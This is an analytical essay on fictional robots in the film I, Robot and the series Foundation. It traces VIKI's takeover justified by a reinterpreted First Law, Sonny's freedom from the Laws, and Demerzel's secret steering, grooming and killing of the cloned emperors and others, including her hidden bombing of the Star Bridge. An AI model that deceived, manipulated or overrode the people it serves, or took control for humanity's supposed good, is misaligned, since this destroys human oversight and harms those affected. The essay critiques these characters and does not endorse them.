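Lanning has left a hologram that calls for Spooner by name. It can give only the answers Lanning recorded, and only to the right questions. A copy of *Hansel and Gretel* lies near the window, and James Cromwell, who plays Lanning, compares his character's clues to the breadcrumbs in that story. Sonny draws his dream for Spooner, and the drawing leads Spooner to the storage yard at Lake Michigan. There the hologram tells him that a revolution is coming. When Spooner asks whose, it says this is the right question and shuts off.

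Lanning chose Spooner for his prejudice against robots. He had rebuilt the detective's body after the crash and, as Spooner later says, "knew I'd love the idea of a robot as the bad guy". The clues can be so indirect because Spooner would keep suspecting a robot, while other detectives would have closed the case as a suicide. Sonny doesn't know his own purpose, so he can't reveal the plan when the police and the company question him.

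Lanning's plan comes close to failing, though TV Tropes admires him as a master planner. Spooner reaches the storage yard as the takeover begins, too late to prevent it. The plan also depends on Sonny surviving. Robertson orders Sonny destroyed, and he escapes only because Calvin secretly puts an ordinary NS-5 in his place. Lanning may have guessed that she would refuse to destroy a robot like Sonny, but he left no clue asking her to spare him.

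### Sonny's answer to VIKI

VIKI can't order Sonny to join her, so she has to persuade him, and for a moment she seems to have succeeded. He seizes Calvin at gunpoint. Then he winks at Spooner, a gesture he learned by watching him, and the two shoot the robots standing guard. VIKI apparently can't tell that Sonny is lying because she has no link to him. When she later asks whether he sees the logic of her plan, he says that he does, but that it seems too heartless.

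Sonny accepts VIKI's logic and doesn't question her forecast that humanity will destroy itself, so he never refutes her argument. Nobody in the film finds out whether the forecast was right.

Sonny may still be giving a reason when he says "heartless," namely that VIKI adds up lives without caring about any of the people living them. That is close to Grau's objection about the separateness of persons. But Sonny doesn't explain what he means, and the word could describe either a wrong calculation or a correct but painful one.

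Sonny comes closer to making the objection through his actions. When Spooner shouts at him to save Calvin, he throws Spooner the canister that can destroy VIKI and goes after Calvin. Varner, in Mind Matters' *I, Robot Review, Part 3*, likes the moment but points out that destroying VIKI would arguably have saved more people. The writers spare Sonny the consequences of his choice, because Spooner catches the canister and destroys VIKI anyway. If Spooner had dropped it, Sonny would have saved one woman and left everybody else under robot rule, and audiences might have found VIKI's calculation harder to dismiss.

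Will Smith, who plays Spooner, says in the pressbook that the problem in the film is "the limits of human logic", not technology. Lanning likewise blames the Laws. So the filmmakers reject VIKI's conclusion but don't refute her argument.

The film's characters could have given VIKI better replies. Varner asks how anyone could calculate the probabilities she relies on, or "weigh a nuclear bomb against a philanthropist". He also jokingly wonders why robots in such stories never decide that they are the threat to humanity and destroy themselves. The joke contains a serious objection, which no one in the film raises. VIKI takes control because people wage wars, and by taking control she starts one. If dangerous rulers must give up power for humanity's sake, she has to show that she isn't one of them.

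### The nanites and the storage yard

Sonny's canister holds nanites, microscopic machines that U.S. Robotics uses to destroy the brains of faulty robots. Calvin's way of getting them into VIKI would take about six minutes, but hundreds of NS-5s are already climbing the building. It is faster to go thirty stories down and inject them straight into VIKI's brain. Spooner falls most of the way and survives partly because of the artificial arm Lanning gave him. After the injection, VIKI's brain fades from blue to gray over several seconds.

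The nanites succeed where the Laws failed because they work no matter how VIKI interprets the Laws. She can only stop people from using them, which is why Lanning needed a robot who could reach them and whom she couldn't command.

The NS-5s immediately return to normal, and people round them up for storage. Spooner can stop them all at once because VIKI controlled them through a single network. Sonny then admits that he killed Lanning to keep a promise to him. Spooner replies that a machine can't commit murder because it isn't a person under the law, so Sonny goes free.

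In the last scene, Sonny travels to Lake Michigan and stands on the hill from his dream. He had thought the man on the hill was Spooner, but the stored robots turn toward Sonny. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes him as a messianic figure, and Looper's *The Ending Of I, Robot Explained* interprets the scene as robots looking to him for "a brighter tomorrow". The film doesn't show what he will ask of them, and the scene is a strange ending for a story about the danger of one mind directing every robot.

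It is also strange that the robot who saves everyone is the only one who can ignore the Laws. Viewers may come away thinking that a robot with a conscience is safer than a robot with rules. Mukerji suspects that they would think so because they have grown fond of Sonny, not because they have thought it through. Sonny is a single robot whom Lanning taught personally, yet he still throws Spooner across a room and kills Lanning, though at Lanning's own request. A company that sold millions of robots like him would be trusting every one of them to choose well.

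The old robots in the storage yard are a better guide than Sonny to why some robots resist VIKI. They don't have his freedom to disobey the Three Laws, but they defend Spooner because the First Law requires them to protect a person in danger. Like Sonny, they have no link to VIKI.

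## How Demerzel serves and steers the cloned emperors

Demerzel has served close to the emperors in the palace of the Galactic Empire for centuries. She controls them mostly by raising them and keeping things from them, and she occasionally kills one. She can't leave, because the man who founded the dynasty programmed her to serve it. Unlike VIKI, she commands no robots and runs no network, and in the first two seasons of *Foundation* she believes she is the last robot left.

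### The Genetic Dynasty

When the series begins, the Empire is about 12,000 years old, and clones of a single emperor, Cleon I, have ruled it for the past 400. Three are alive at any time. Brother Dawn is the youngest and is learning to rule, Brother Day rules, and Brother Dusk has retired and gives advice. According to Rosen (2022), a new clone emerges from a tank roughly every 30 years. The others then each move up a place, and the oldest takes the name Brother Darkness and goes to his death. Their subjects call each of them "Empire".

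Demerzel is the majordomo, the head of the imperial household, a humbler title than First Minister, the post Asimov gave his Demerzel. Laura Birn, who plays her, told CBR that Demerzel is the Cleons' mother, nurse, teacher and adviser, and that whenever she holds a newborn Cleon she knows she will take him to his grave. The emperors know that she is a robot and keep it secret. They don't know how she came to serve them, and Cleon I arranged for them not to wonder about it.

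### The boy who found her

The ninth episode of season 2 goes back about 600 years, to when a young prince named Cleon finds a hidden staircase while playing in the palace. It leads to a chamber where Demerzel lies sliced into pieces and held in stasis. He takes her for a statue until she speaks. An emperor called Aburanis had imprisoned her some 5,000 years earlier, after the war between humans and robots. According to Cora Buhlert's review, *Foundation travels “Long Ago, Not Far Away” and blows up its own premise*, he enjoyed torturing her and also studied her in the hope of building more robots, a skill humans had lost. After he died, everyone forgot she was there.

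Demerzel asks the boy to set her free. When she realizes how young he is, she offers him stories instead, and he keeps coming back for them without telling his parents. Years later his mother dies and he becomes emperor. Demerzel reminds him that he can now do whatever he wants, mentions that she was once a general, and says she would make a good adviser if he let her out. He refuses. In middle age he puts her back together and brings her clothes, but he keeps her behind a force field.

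TV Obsessive (2023) describes these visits as careful grooming, which seems right, since she is cultivating a child to get something from him. She has also been a prisoner for 5,000 years, and he is the first person who can help her. Even so, it takes her most of his life to get out.

Cleon is an old man by the time he agrees to let Demerzel out of her cage. He has called off his marriage because she is the only woman he wants. When she tells him that he needs an heir and that she can't give him one, he proposes a dynasty of his own clones, whom he thinks of as the couple's children. They will rule with her beside them. He lets her out and asks whether robots used to have laws, the first of which forbade them to harm a human, and she says they did. Before she can do anything more, he installs a device in her brain. She tells him that this isn't freedom, but he kneels and offers her the galaxy.

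In the ComicBook.com interview *Foundation's Laura Birn Reveals Demerzel's Secrets In Season 2*, Birn describes the scene as a fight for freedom that Demerzel wins for a second and then loses. Birn thinks this gives Demerzel a reason for the games she plays afterwards.

### What the device does

No character lists the device's rules, so viewers have to work them out from what Demerzel can and can't do. According to Buhlert, the device forces her to obey Cleon and prevents her from harming him, but leaves her able to harm everybody else. TheWrap adds that Cleon programmed her to love him. By the end of season 2, according to Ready Steady Cut's *Foundation Season 2 Ending Explained* (2023), Demerzel admits to both loving and loathing him and attributes this to her programming. But Cleon had good reason to make her love him and none to make her loathe him, so the loathing is probably her own.

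In season 3, Demerzel admits that she "cannot weigh love against freedom", because freedom would win (Fangirlish, 2025). Taken literally, this means that the device stops her from finishing the comparison, rather than making her prefer the Cleons to her liberty. VIKI adds up the gains and losses and does whatever the total favors, which Demerzel can't do even though she knows what the result would be.

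Asimov's Three Laws put human safety above obedience, and the device reverses that priority by making Demerzel obey one family even if it means killing. Buhlert complains that nobody could switch off the Laws this easily in Asimov's books, and she wonders where Cleon found a programmer capable of doing it when the Empire had forgotten how to build robots thousands of years before. The series doesn't explain, and the objection is a good one, since everything Demerzel does for the Cleons depends on the device.

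### Managing the emperors

Demerzel steers the Cleons mainly through how she raises them. In SlashFilm's *Foundation's Lee Pace And Laura Birn On Their Characters' Contradictory Relationship*, Birn says that the Cleons live in a small, closed bubble with few other people, and that Demerzel controls everything they know. Lee Pace, who plays Brother Day, says she has conditioned each Day to believe that he is the rightful emperor of the galaxy. This works better than giving orders would, because an emperor who has learned from her how to think about power will usually want what she wants him to want and think the idea was his own.

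Cleon I's plan also requires the clones' memories to have gaps. In season 2, Dusk and Dawn visit the palace archive of the emperors' memories and find that the first Cleon's collection is much larger than theirs. Dusk later realizes that he has never questioned where Demerzel came from or what her role is, and that somebody must have made sure of this. Until then he defends her, insisting that she is no threat and is the closest thing the Cleons have to family (Buhlert, *Foundation Discovers “The Last Empress”*, 2023).

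Day begins to doubt Demerzel only because of an outsider, Rue Corintha. Rue is a former concubine of his who now advises Queen Sareth, whom he plans to marry. The palace erased Rue's memories of her time there when she left, but her home, Cloud Dominion, can restore them. She and Sareth have already learned from a palace caregiver's recorded memories that Demerzel is a robot. Editing the emperors' minds doesn't protect Demerzel from people who grew up elsewhere, which may be one reason she dislikes the marriage.

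Demerzel also deals with the dynasty's rivals. She hints to Queen Sareth that she was involved in the murder of Sareth's entire family, and Sareth then gets Day to confirm his own part in it. When the palace learns that Seldon's Foundation has survived on the remote planet Terminus, Demerzel brings a disgraced general, Bel Riose, back from a prison colony to investigate.

Demerzel often fails to raise the emperors well. The Day of season 2, the seventeenth Cleon, is vain, violent and determined to end the clone line by marrying and fathering a child. Demerzel tells him that she was away on errands for much of his childhood, and that this is probably why he turned out as he did. She also says that she began a sexual relationship with him when he was an adult, hoping to correct his flaws. She apologizes for being unable to help him and leaves. Buhlert calls this the worst thing anyone says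 to him in the episode.

### Kneeling to Zephyr Halima

Demerzel has beliefs that the dynasty doesn't always share. She is a devout follower of Luminism, one of the Empire's major religions. In season 1, the religion's leader dies, and a priestess, Zephyr Halima Ifa, campaigns to succeed her by preaching an old doctrine that clones have no souls. The doctrine threatens the Cleons' claim to rule, so Day travels to the Maiden, the religion's holy moon, to support a rival candidate. Halima gives a speech that wins over the crowd, and Demerzel kneels to her.

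Day hasn't forbidden Demerzel to kneel, but his wishes are plain, and he is furious when she does. She answers that kneeling can't have been disloyal, because her programming would have stopped her from acting against the Empire.

Demerzel's argument holds as long as the device can recognize disloyalty. But no simple rule could identify kneeling as treason, because that depends on who is watching, what they will conclude and whether it will weaken the throne, and only Demerzel is in a position to judge. If the device relies on her judgment, her ability to kneel proves only that she didn't think of it as a betrayal. She might have been mistaken, or have found a way of not thinking about it. In *I, Robot*, Calvin dismisses Spooner's suspicions on similar grounds, arguing that the Laws make it impossible for a robot to murder anybody. Demerzel uses the argument in her own defense, and Day cannot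 check it.

Demerzel may well be sincere. The device seems to control her actions but not her convictions, so she can act on them when it requires nothing in particular. Birn told CBR that Demerzel has her own world and dreams and has developed a soul, but would never betray her programming.

### The killing of Halima

Day then walks the Spiral, a brutal desert pilgrimage in Halima's religion. He sees nothing, but returns claiming to have seen a sacred flower. The priestesses accept this as proof that he has a soul, which makes Halima's doctrine sacrilege and ends her chances. Demerzel once made the same pilgrimage, and before leaving the Maiden she tells Halima that she did receive a vision, according to the fan wiki on Fandom.

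Day orders Demerzel to kill Halima, although Halima has already lost and the dynasty hardly needs her dead. Demerzel believes the killing is wrong, but the device makes her obey. She goes to Halima's room and explains through tears that she is the last intelligent robot in the galaxy and has no choice. Halima, a priestess who has denied that the emperors have souls, replies, "I know that you have a soul" (quoted by Inverse). Demerzel secretes a poison through her skin and kills her with it.

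Explaining this death requires no theory about Demerzel's long-term plans. It does little for the dynasty and nothing obvious for humanity, so it is the clearest evidence that the device can compel her against her will. It also looks like a punishment, because Day could send other killers but picks the one person at court who reveres the victim. In the SlashFilm interview, Birn says that Day wants to hurt Demerzel partly because he fears she is too powerful for him.

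Birn's favorite moment in the scene is Halima's forgiveness, because someone finally sees Demerzel for who she is, while the emperors take her for granted. When Birn told her six-year-old son that the character was good deep down but did bad things, he asked how that was possible, and she wasn't sure. If Demerzel couldn't refuse, most of the blame for Halima's death belongs to Day and the first Cleon. That excuse is weaker for some of her later killings, when nobody tells her what to do.

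### The killing of Brother Dawn

In season 1, Dawn, the fourteenth Cleon, is color-blind, which no Cleon should be. He hides it because he fears the others will replace him. He falls in love with a palace gardener and tries to run away with her. She turns out to belong to a rebel group that altered his genes so that he would feel different and want to leave. The rebels meant to replace him with an obedient clone of their own. Dusk catches them and wants Dawn dead. Day, changed by the journey to the Maiden, wants to let him live.

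The two older men come to blows over it. Dawn takes shelter in Demerzel's arms, and she snaps his neck. TechRadar's *Foundation episode 10 recap* reports that she explains the killing as loyalty to the dynasty. Afterwards, alone in her room, she screams and tears the skin from her metal skull.

Day has no time to give Demerzel an order, but he has made his decision, and she ignores it. On the Maiden she carried out an emperor's wish that she hated. Her behavior in both cases fits a ranking that resembles the Three Laws:

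1. Demerzel must preserve the Genetic Dynasty.
2. She must obey the emperors and not harm them, unless the dynasty's survival requires it.
3. She may act on her own beliefs where neither of these rules applies.

No character states these rules on screen. If the device prevents Demerzel from harming Cleon, she should not have been able to kill one of his clones. She can do so only if "Cleon" now means the whole line of emperors, which would let her kill a single clone to protect the line. VIKI made the same change when she read "a human being" as "humanity", which let her sacrifice the individuals she was supposed to protect.

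Season 1 doesn't settle whether Cleon I built this reading into the device or Demerzel arrived at it herself. Season 2 suggests Cleon I built it in. He left a hologram of himself in the hidden chamber, and when a later Dusk learns the truth there, the hologram imprisons Dusk without hesitation. Cleon I evidently cared more about his plan than about any one copy.

The Avocado's *Foundation Season 1 Episode 10* (2021) reads the scene through Asimov's Zeroth Law, with Demerzel following a long-term plan to protect humanity from itself, but also notes that she puts the dynasty first. At this stage, her loyalty to the dynasty is enough to explain the killing. She says she is loyal to the dynasty, and nothing she does in the scene depends on the fate of humanity. The Zeroth Law would explain the killing only if she already thought humanity needed the Cleons.

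The killing also achieves very little. The A.V. Club's *In its finale, Foundation narrows the entire galaxy down to two people* points out that it was all for nothing, since Day learns that the tampering had reached the genetic code of Cleon I, the source of every copy, which makes Day himself impure. If Demerzel's programming required exact copies, she would have to kill him too and would have nobody to replace him. She goes on serving altered Cleons for generations, so she must be protecting the succession, with its three brothers and its unchanging face. Dawn endangered that by running away and nearly letting an impostor into the palace.

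### Dusk, Rue and the framing of Sareth

Season 2 takes place more than a century later and begins with an attack on the new Day while he is in bed with Demerzel. Assassins from a group called the Blind Angels slice off part of her head and wound him with a poisoned blade before she kills the last of them. In the finale, Demerzel confesses that she hired them to steer Day away from marrying Sareth, according to TV Obsessive. Ready Steady Cut writes that she meant only to frighten him.

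The attack was meant to frighten Day, but it nearly killed him. Either Demerzel was sure that she could stop the assassins and treat the poison in time, or the rule against harming an emperor no longer bound her because Day meant to end the clone line. The episodes allow both explanations. Day was not deterred, and Demerzel went along with the marriage in public. She then altered bank records to make it look as if Sareth had paid the assassins, a crime punishable by death.

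Day plans to have a child with Sareth, which would continue Cleon's family by ordinary birth. Demerzel works against the plan anyway. She is evidently bound to the arrangement Cleon I designed, in which clones rule with her beside them, and an heir with a mother of his own would leave no place for her.

Dusk and Rue find the hidden chamber, where the hologram of Cleon I tells them Demerzel's history and then switches on a force field around them. A sensor alerts Demerzel, who is on the other side of the galaxy with Day's fleet. Day wants her to stay, but she leaves anyway, so the chamber's alert takes priority over a living emperor's command.

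Auralcrave (2023) attributes the deaths that follow to her programming, which requires decisive action to preserve the Empire. No living emperor has ordered them, and Demerzel doesn't want to kill Dusk, whom she has known since his birth. But he and Rue now know who runs the palace and how, and they have worked out who sent the assassins. Dusk understands that he was doomed as soon as he walked into the room. He tells her that he forgives her and still loves her, which shows that her training still works on him even though he knows its purpose.

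The camera turns away before they die, and some viewers hoped that they had survived. David Goyer, the showrunner, told TheWrap that Demerzel snapped their necks. While forgiving her, Dusk had smeared green paint on her neck as a message for Dawn. Dawn reads it as the sign of a traitor, frees Sareth, who is pregnant with his child, and escapes with her. Day dies in a fight with Bel Riose aboard his flagship. Demerzel loses all three emperors within a single episode and wakes three new clones to replace them.

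Demerzel has far more freedom here than she had with Halima on the Maiden, where Day chose the victim and Demerzel suffered for it. In season 2 she makes the plans herself. The device may explain why she had to protect the clone line and silence the people who had found her out, but not why she chose to do it by framing Sareth for a capital crime. She is therefore responsible for at least some of the means, even though her goal was programmed.

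### Who rules the Empire

Cleon I meant Demerzel to be his real successor. In the hidden chamber, his hologram confirms what Dusk and Dawn have already guessed: in Buhlert's summary, the Cleons are figureheads and Demerzel is the true ruler. TheWrap says she has run the Empire ever since Cleon I freed her. Sci-Fi Bulletin calls her the show's "true villain", who controls everything.

Those descriptions leave out how often the emperors overrule her. In the ninth episode of season 2, Day lands on Terminus and then visits the Vault, the structure that houses a digital copy of Hari Seldon, despite her objections to both. Soon afterwards he has Riose crash a warship into Terminus, which destroys the planet, and Demerzel watches in tears from the ship that is taking her home. In season 1, an earlier Day bombs two worlds in revenge for a terrorist attack. A figurehead couldn't destroy planets against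 the real ruler's advice, so the living emperor seems to have the last word on any matter that doesn't threaten the dynasty.

When Day and Demerzel enter the Vault, Seldon treats Demerzel as the person in charge and speaks mostly to her. He tells Day that the Empire will fall whether or not he marries Sareth, and offers to teach Demerzel to use the Prime Radiant, the device that contains his equations for predicting the future. Day only wants to hear that the mathematics is wrong, and storms out. Seldon gives the Prime Radiant to Demerzel because he judges that she understands his purpose and, unlike Day, will still be there in a century to act on it. It gives her a forecast of where the dynasty is heading, which Cleon I never planned for her to have.

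In the SlashFilm interview, Pace says of Day and Demerzel that "he owns her" and "she owns him". A Cleon can order Demerzel to do almost anything, as Halima's death shows, but she shapes the man who gives the orders and can help to replace him if he endangers the line. Her power lasts longer, because every emperor dies and she raises the next one. By season 3, Day has largely stopped bothering to rule. Pace tells Space.com, in *'Foundation' stars Laura Birn & Lee Pace talk heavy burdens*, that the Cleons are all very small-minded compared with her.

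It is harder to judge whether she would rule this way if she were free. Goyer says he knew from the start of season 1 that she was the power behind the throne, and that he expected the flashback to turn viewers' fear of her into sympathy. But when asked in The Playlist's *‘Foundation’* (2023) whether her growing power was a red herring or something more, he replied, "Can the answer be both?" Birn presents her as both guiding events from behind the scenes and serving faithfully. She told Gizmodo that before season 3 Demerzel had always thought she knew the right way to guide the galaxy and the Cleons, which suggests Demerzel had a policy of her own. SlashFilm's *Foundation Season 3's Most Tragic Death, Explained By The Showrunner* compares Demerzel to a hostage with Stockholm syndrome and describes her programmed devotion as having become a kind of real love.

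The end of season 2 comes closest to testing whether Demerzel follows her own will or that of Cleon I, who has been dead for centuries. For a short time there is no emperor left on Trantor, the capital. Demerzel holds the palace, the cloning tanks and the Prime Radiant, and nobody alive can give her orders. If she wanted only her freedom, this would be the time to take it, but she wakes three new masters. This suggests that Cleon I's will prevails. However, a free Demerzel might also have woken them, since the galaxy expects a Cleon on the throne and she would need one to govern through.

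## The Zeroth Law, the Robot Wars and Demerzel's death

Season 3 (2025) begins 152 years after Demerzel woke the three replacement emperors. She has kept the Prime Radiant since then and now consults it every day. The Empire has survived, but according to TV Obsessive's *Foundation S3E1 Recap and Analysis* (2025), it has shrunk to 6,342 worlds, a number it can sustain, while Seldon's Foundation has grown to more than 800. In Asimov's novels, the Empire had already collapsed by this point. Ebling Mis, a self-taught student of psychohistory, warns the digital Seldon in the Vault that the Empire is holding on better than originally forecast. Seldon replies that this is probably because he gave the Empire the Prime Radiant.

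Then the Prime Radiant's forecast changes overnight to show the Empire falling in four months, and perhaps the human species dying out as well. The threat is the Mule, a conqueror who controls minds and whom Seldon's plan did not predict. The emperors are in poor shape to respond. Day has given up ruling in favor of drugs and calls Demerzel "it". Dusk has ten days left before the Ascension, the ceremony in which a beam of light reduces the oldest Cleon to ash.

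### The war over the Zeroth Law

Demerzel confides in Zephyr Vorellis, a priestess of Luminism, in meetings that resemble both confession and therapy. Gizmodo's *Foundation Just Dropped a Huge Terrifying Twist* explains that Vorellis agrees to lose her memory of each meeting when it ends and regain it before the next. Because Vorellis can't warn anybody in between, Demerzel can safely admit things that would ruin the dynasty. Her confessions are also better evidence of her motives than anything she tells the emperors, since she has little to gain by lying to Vorellis.

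In the first episode, Demerzel explains how the robots died out. As they grew in number, they began to argue about what counted as harming a human being. One robot then proposed a Zeroth Law that would rank above the other three, according to /Film's *Foundation Season 3 Finally Explains How The Robot Wars Started*. Looper's *Foundation Season 3* quotes Demerzel as saying it would "prioritize humanity as a whole over the fate of any one human".

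The new law didn't settle the argument. Humans kept heading toward their own destruction, so a robot that accepted the law might have to hurt some of them to save the rest. /Film's *Foundation's Showrunner Has A Perfect Spin-Off Pitch* describes the robots' choice between killing some people to stop humans from annihilating each other and letting the species go extinct rather than kill a single person.

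The robots' rules would push them from a disagreement about ethics toward war. If a robot accepts the Zeroth Law and expects humanity to destroy itself, it must act against any robot that gets in its way, because that robot is helping to bring about the extinction. A robot that rejects the new law sees the first one preparing to kill human beings, and the First Law forbids it to stand by. The Laws protect robots only by requiring each to protect itself, and that duty ranks last. Both sides could therefore have a duty to destroy each other while obeying their rules.

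*I, Robot* contains a small version of the Robot Wars, when the old robots in the storage yard fight VIKI's NS-5s to protect Spooner. VIKI decided for every robot on her network that protecting humanity justified harming individual humans, whereas the robots in Demerzel's story had to decide for themselves and disagreed.

Demerzel tells Vorellis that one robot, following the Zeroth Law, killed an important man, and that this doomed them all. Humans then destroyed the robots, whose remains lie under an orchard on Trantor.

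Goyer describes the quarrel more bluntly in Bald Move's *David Goyer Season 3 Interview and Behind the Scenes!* (2025). He says the surviving robots fall into two factions, one "not so into the idea of humans" and the other possibly willing to work with them, and that the civil war was about what to do with people. /Film also describes one side as ready to let humanity die and be free of the Laws. In the other version, both sides still want to do right by humans but disagree about how. Both versions may be true of different robots, but only the second makes the Zeroth Law itself the cause of the war.

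### Why Asimov's robots had no such war

In Asimov's *Robots and Empire*, only two robots, Daneel and Giskard, know about the Zeroth Law, which they work out in long private conversations. Looper recounts how Daneel protects Giskard instead of Gladia, the woman beside him, explaining that the Zeroth Law puts Giskard first because he could be of more service to humanity. Giskard later applies the law on a far larger scale by letting Earth slowly become radioactive, which he hopes will drive people out to settle the galaxy. This choice destroys him and leaves Daneel as humanity's secret guardian.

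The Zeroth Law is just as vague in the novels as in the series. When a single robot can't tell whether an act would help humanity, it hesitates, as Daneel does, or breaks down, as Giskard does. In a whole population of robots, some will probably be confident enough to act anyway, and others confident enough to stop them. Asimov avoids this conflict by limiting the law to Daneel and his friend Giskard, who soon dies.

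Secrecy also protects Daneel, because people can't turn against a guardian they don't know about. In the series, a single killing turned people against every robot, presumably including the ones who had fought to prevent such killings.

The eighth episode of season 3 confirms that Demerzel and Daneel are the same robot, after Goyer obtained special permission to use the name Daneel. But Asimov's Daneel was free to act on the Zeroth Law for 20,000 years, whereas Demerzel spent 5,000 of them in pieces and then had to serve the Cleons.

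### The bind Demerzel is in

Cleon I's device made Demerzel protect one family instead of humanity, which TV Obsessive calls a complete reversal of the Zeroth Law. The new forecast raises the question of what happens to her when the family is gone, and TV Obsessive wonders whether she will go back to guiding humanity. Its *Foundation S3E4 Recap and Analysis* (2025) interprets the title of the fourth episode, "The Stress of Her Regard", as a reference to the strain of this approaching change.

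If the dynasty fell and humanity survived, she could wait for the device to release her. But if both end within the same few months, it will release her too late to help anyone. She would have to start protecting humanity while she is still allowed to protect only the dynasty. The two goals also conflict. /Film notes that Seldon expects the Empire's destruction to ensure humanity's survival, so every year she adds to the Empire may come at the expense of the people she used to serve.

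The Prime Radiant makes this more painful for her. Daneel wanted psychohistory because he couldn't tell which actions would help humanity. Demerzel now has it, but the device lets her use it only for the Cleons. Birn told Reactor that the forecasts make Demerzel wonder whether she has a choice, and that the idea frightens her. In the Bald Move interview, Goyer says Demerzel goes through an "AI meltdown" during the season, and that Seldon intended this when he gave her the device.

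Demerzel's distraction helps Dusk hide the Novacula, a weapon that creates black holes, which he has spent decades diverting money to build. Goyer says it takes her by surprise. He explains that she isn't omniscient because she has no connection to the Empire's networks and learns about the world only through her own eyes and ears. VIKI, who watched her inventor through the building he worked in, would have been much harder to deceive.

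### The Star Bridge

In the fourth episode, Demerzel tells Vorellis about a 300-year-old crime. In the series' first episode, bombers destroyed the Star Bridge, an elevator that connected Trantor's surface to an orbital platform. It fell on the city and killed hundreds of millions of people, according to /Film's *Foundation Season 3's Big Twist Just Changed Everything We Thought We Knew*. Seldon and his colleague Gaal Dornick had just been sentenced to death for predicting the Empire's fall. The palace blamed the planets Anacreon and Thespis for the bombing, and Day later bombed them in revenge. Demerzel announced that Seldon and Gaal would be exiled to Terminus instead of executed, and Seldon's followers established the Foundation there.

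She now admits that she ordered the attack and armed the bombers. She explains that Seldon's following was growing, and that executing him would have made him a martyr and rallied people against the Cleons. She judged that the dynasty's survival depended on the Foundation's early success.

Her reasoning explains why she wanted Seldon alive, but not the bombing. She had raised the Day who meant to execute him, and she could have warned him in private that killing Seldon would create a martyr. She may have tried, or she may have thought only a disaster would make Day take the forecasts seriously, but the accounts of her confession mention no attempt to save Seldon by less destructive means.

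The confession also shows how little the device restrains her. VIKI has to claim that the people she kills will save a greater number, while Demerzel has to show only that an act helps the Cleons, however many strangers die. The device doesn't even protect the Cleons' subjects on their own capital.

She may have had another motive. /Film's *Foundation Season 3's Biggest Moment Reveals The Show's True Protagonist* says she bombed the Star Bridge because the Foundation's growth would benefit humanity. The device would have let her act on that motive if she could also find a reason that served the dynasty. She gives Vorellis only the dynastic reason, so nobody can tell whether she believed it or needed it as permission to act.

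Her dealings with Seldon support the second possibility. But Why Tho reports that in the sixth episode, with her hand around Gaal's throat, she reveals that Seldon knew she was a robot and that she worked with him. She gave him her memories and the data she had gathered, which helped him create psychohistory. A loyal servant of the dynasty would have good reason to want an accurate forecast of its future, but much less reason to give Seldon the means to predict its fall in public.

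Goyer wrote flashbacks for both confessions and agreed to cut them to save money. In one, Demerzel finds Seldon in the Imperial Library, tells him that she knows what he is doing and demands a reason not to expose him. In the other, she stands without a spacesuit on the hull of the ship carrying him to Terminus, her hair floating and the scar left by the Star Bridge burning on the planet below, and talks about the screams. That scene would have cost about $2 million.

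He also says that she wants to be free and had been looking for a way out of her restraints long before she met Seldon. She would agree that the rule of cloned emperors can't last, but her programming forces her to support it. Goyer thinks that without the Foundation and the Prime Radiant, the Empire would have taken much longer to fall, and a much longer dark age would have followed.

### Help for the Second Foundation

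Demerzel defends the throne until the end. In the ninth episode, the head of the Galactic Council and other dignitaries, including Vorellis, are waiting in the throne room to hand Trantor to the Mule. According to But Why Tho, Demerzel walks in and tells them there will be no gift. During the season she also calls herself "Empire", as if she were one of the Cleons. Goyer says she is only saying aloud what had always been true.

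In the same episode, however, she considers helping the Second Foundation, a hidden group of telepaths whom Seldon and Gaal have trained to steer his plan. They threaten the Empire, but the forecast includes her help. She discusses the problem in the library with Kalle, a woman who also guided Seldon and is probably a robot. /Film's *Robots To Think With* quotes Kalle's summary of the paradox: "What should be the output is now the input". Normally, Demerzel would decide whether to help, and the forecast would follow from her decision. Now she knows the result before she has found a reason that the device will accept.

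Demerzel isn't sure that helping would "satisfy my programming". Kalle tells her that loyalty and betrayal both remain possible, and that her best choice is a deferred betrayal. Demerzel can keep helping without deciding what the help is for. After kneeling to Halima in season 1, she argued that she could not have been disloyal. This time she avoids the question by putting off her decision.

/Film compares Kalle's remark that it helps "to have someone to think with" to Daneel and Giskard's conversations about the Zeroth Law. Demerzel has been more alone than they were, because her only regular confidante forgets everything when she leaves the room.

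### The robot head and the trap

The Day of season 3 despises Demerzel at first but ends up trying to free her. While he is away from the palace, he has a hallucination that makes him see her as a captive, like himself. Then the Inheritance, a cult that worships robots, puts him on trial because Cleon I massacred most of its members centuries ago. The cult expects a robot to save humanity, and Day realizes that the robot is Demerzel. Inverse's *Robot Overlords* compares the cult to Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", with the difference that its members are praying for robots to take charge, while the people in Asimov's story don't know how far the Machines already have.

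Day fights his way out with the cult's holiest relic, the Brazen Head, a robot head that still partly works. TV Obsessive's *Foundation S3E10 Recap and Analysis* (2025) describes how he brings it to Demerzel's rooms in the finale and kneels before her. She is stunned that another robot has survived and would rather believe it is dead. Day tells her he heard it speak.

The head could free Demerzel through a clasp, a link through which robots share their thoughts. A clasp would override Cleon I's programming, so she refuses to try it. Goyer says the device has also taken away her ability to clasp. Day can't persuade her to be freed, however much she wants her freedom, because the device makes her protect it. He has more success with Kalle's approach, asking her only to help him find out whether the head still works. This commits her to nothing, and they begin.

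An alarm from the cloning tanks interrupts them. Dusk was due to have his nanites, tiny machines that heal his injuries, removed before the Ascension. Instead, he has walked past the medical room to the tanks and planted explosives there. He blows up the clones one after another, including many floors of spares in a tower overhead. He keeps one newborn Dawn and carries it to the chamber where the beam is ready for him.

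On her way there, Demerzel meets Ambassador Quent, the Foundation's envoy, and tells her to fetch a triangular book from her rooms and take it to the library. Quent does so, and the librarian leads her to Preem Palver, the head of the Second Foundation, who has his own Prime Radiant. Demerzel's deferred betrayal has reached the Second Foundation, as she intended, without her having to call it a betrayal.

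In the chamber, Dusk has laid the baby where the beam will strike. Day tries to hold Demerzel back and, according to TechRadar's *Foundation season 3 ending explained*, offers to put off Dusk's death. Dusk fires the beam anyway. Demerzel pushes Day aside and throws herself over the baby. The beam burns them both up, leaving a pool of metal, her head and the Prime Radiant, which she was carrying inside her body.

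Dusk then takes the throne. Day attacks him there, but Dusk survives the beating because he still has his nanites, and he shoots Day dead. Seldon had predicted that darkness would follow the dynasty. Dusk fulfills the prediction literally by ruling as Brother Darkness, the name he was supposed to die under.

### When Demerzel becomes free

Goyer told /Film that he wanted the season to be about the fall of the Empire and Demerzel's freedom. The device loses its hold on her once the tanks and the baby are gone because, he explained, "There's nothing to protect". But "the moment she's free is also the moment that she dies", he said, because Dusk doesn't trust her to take his side afterwards and arranges to destroy her and the dynasty together.

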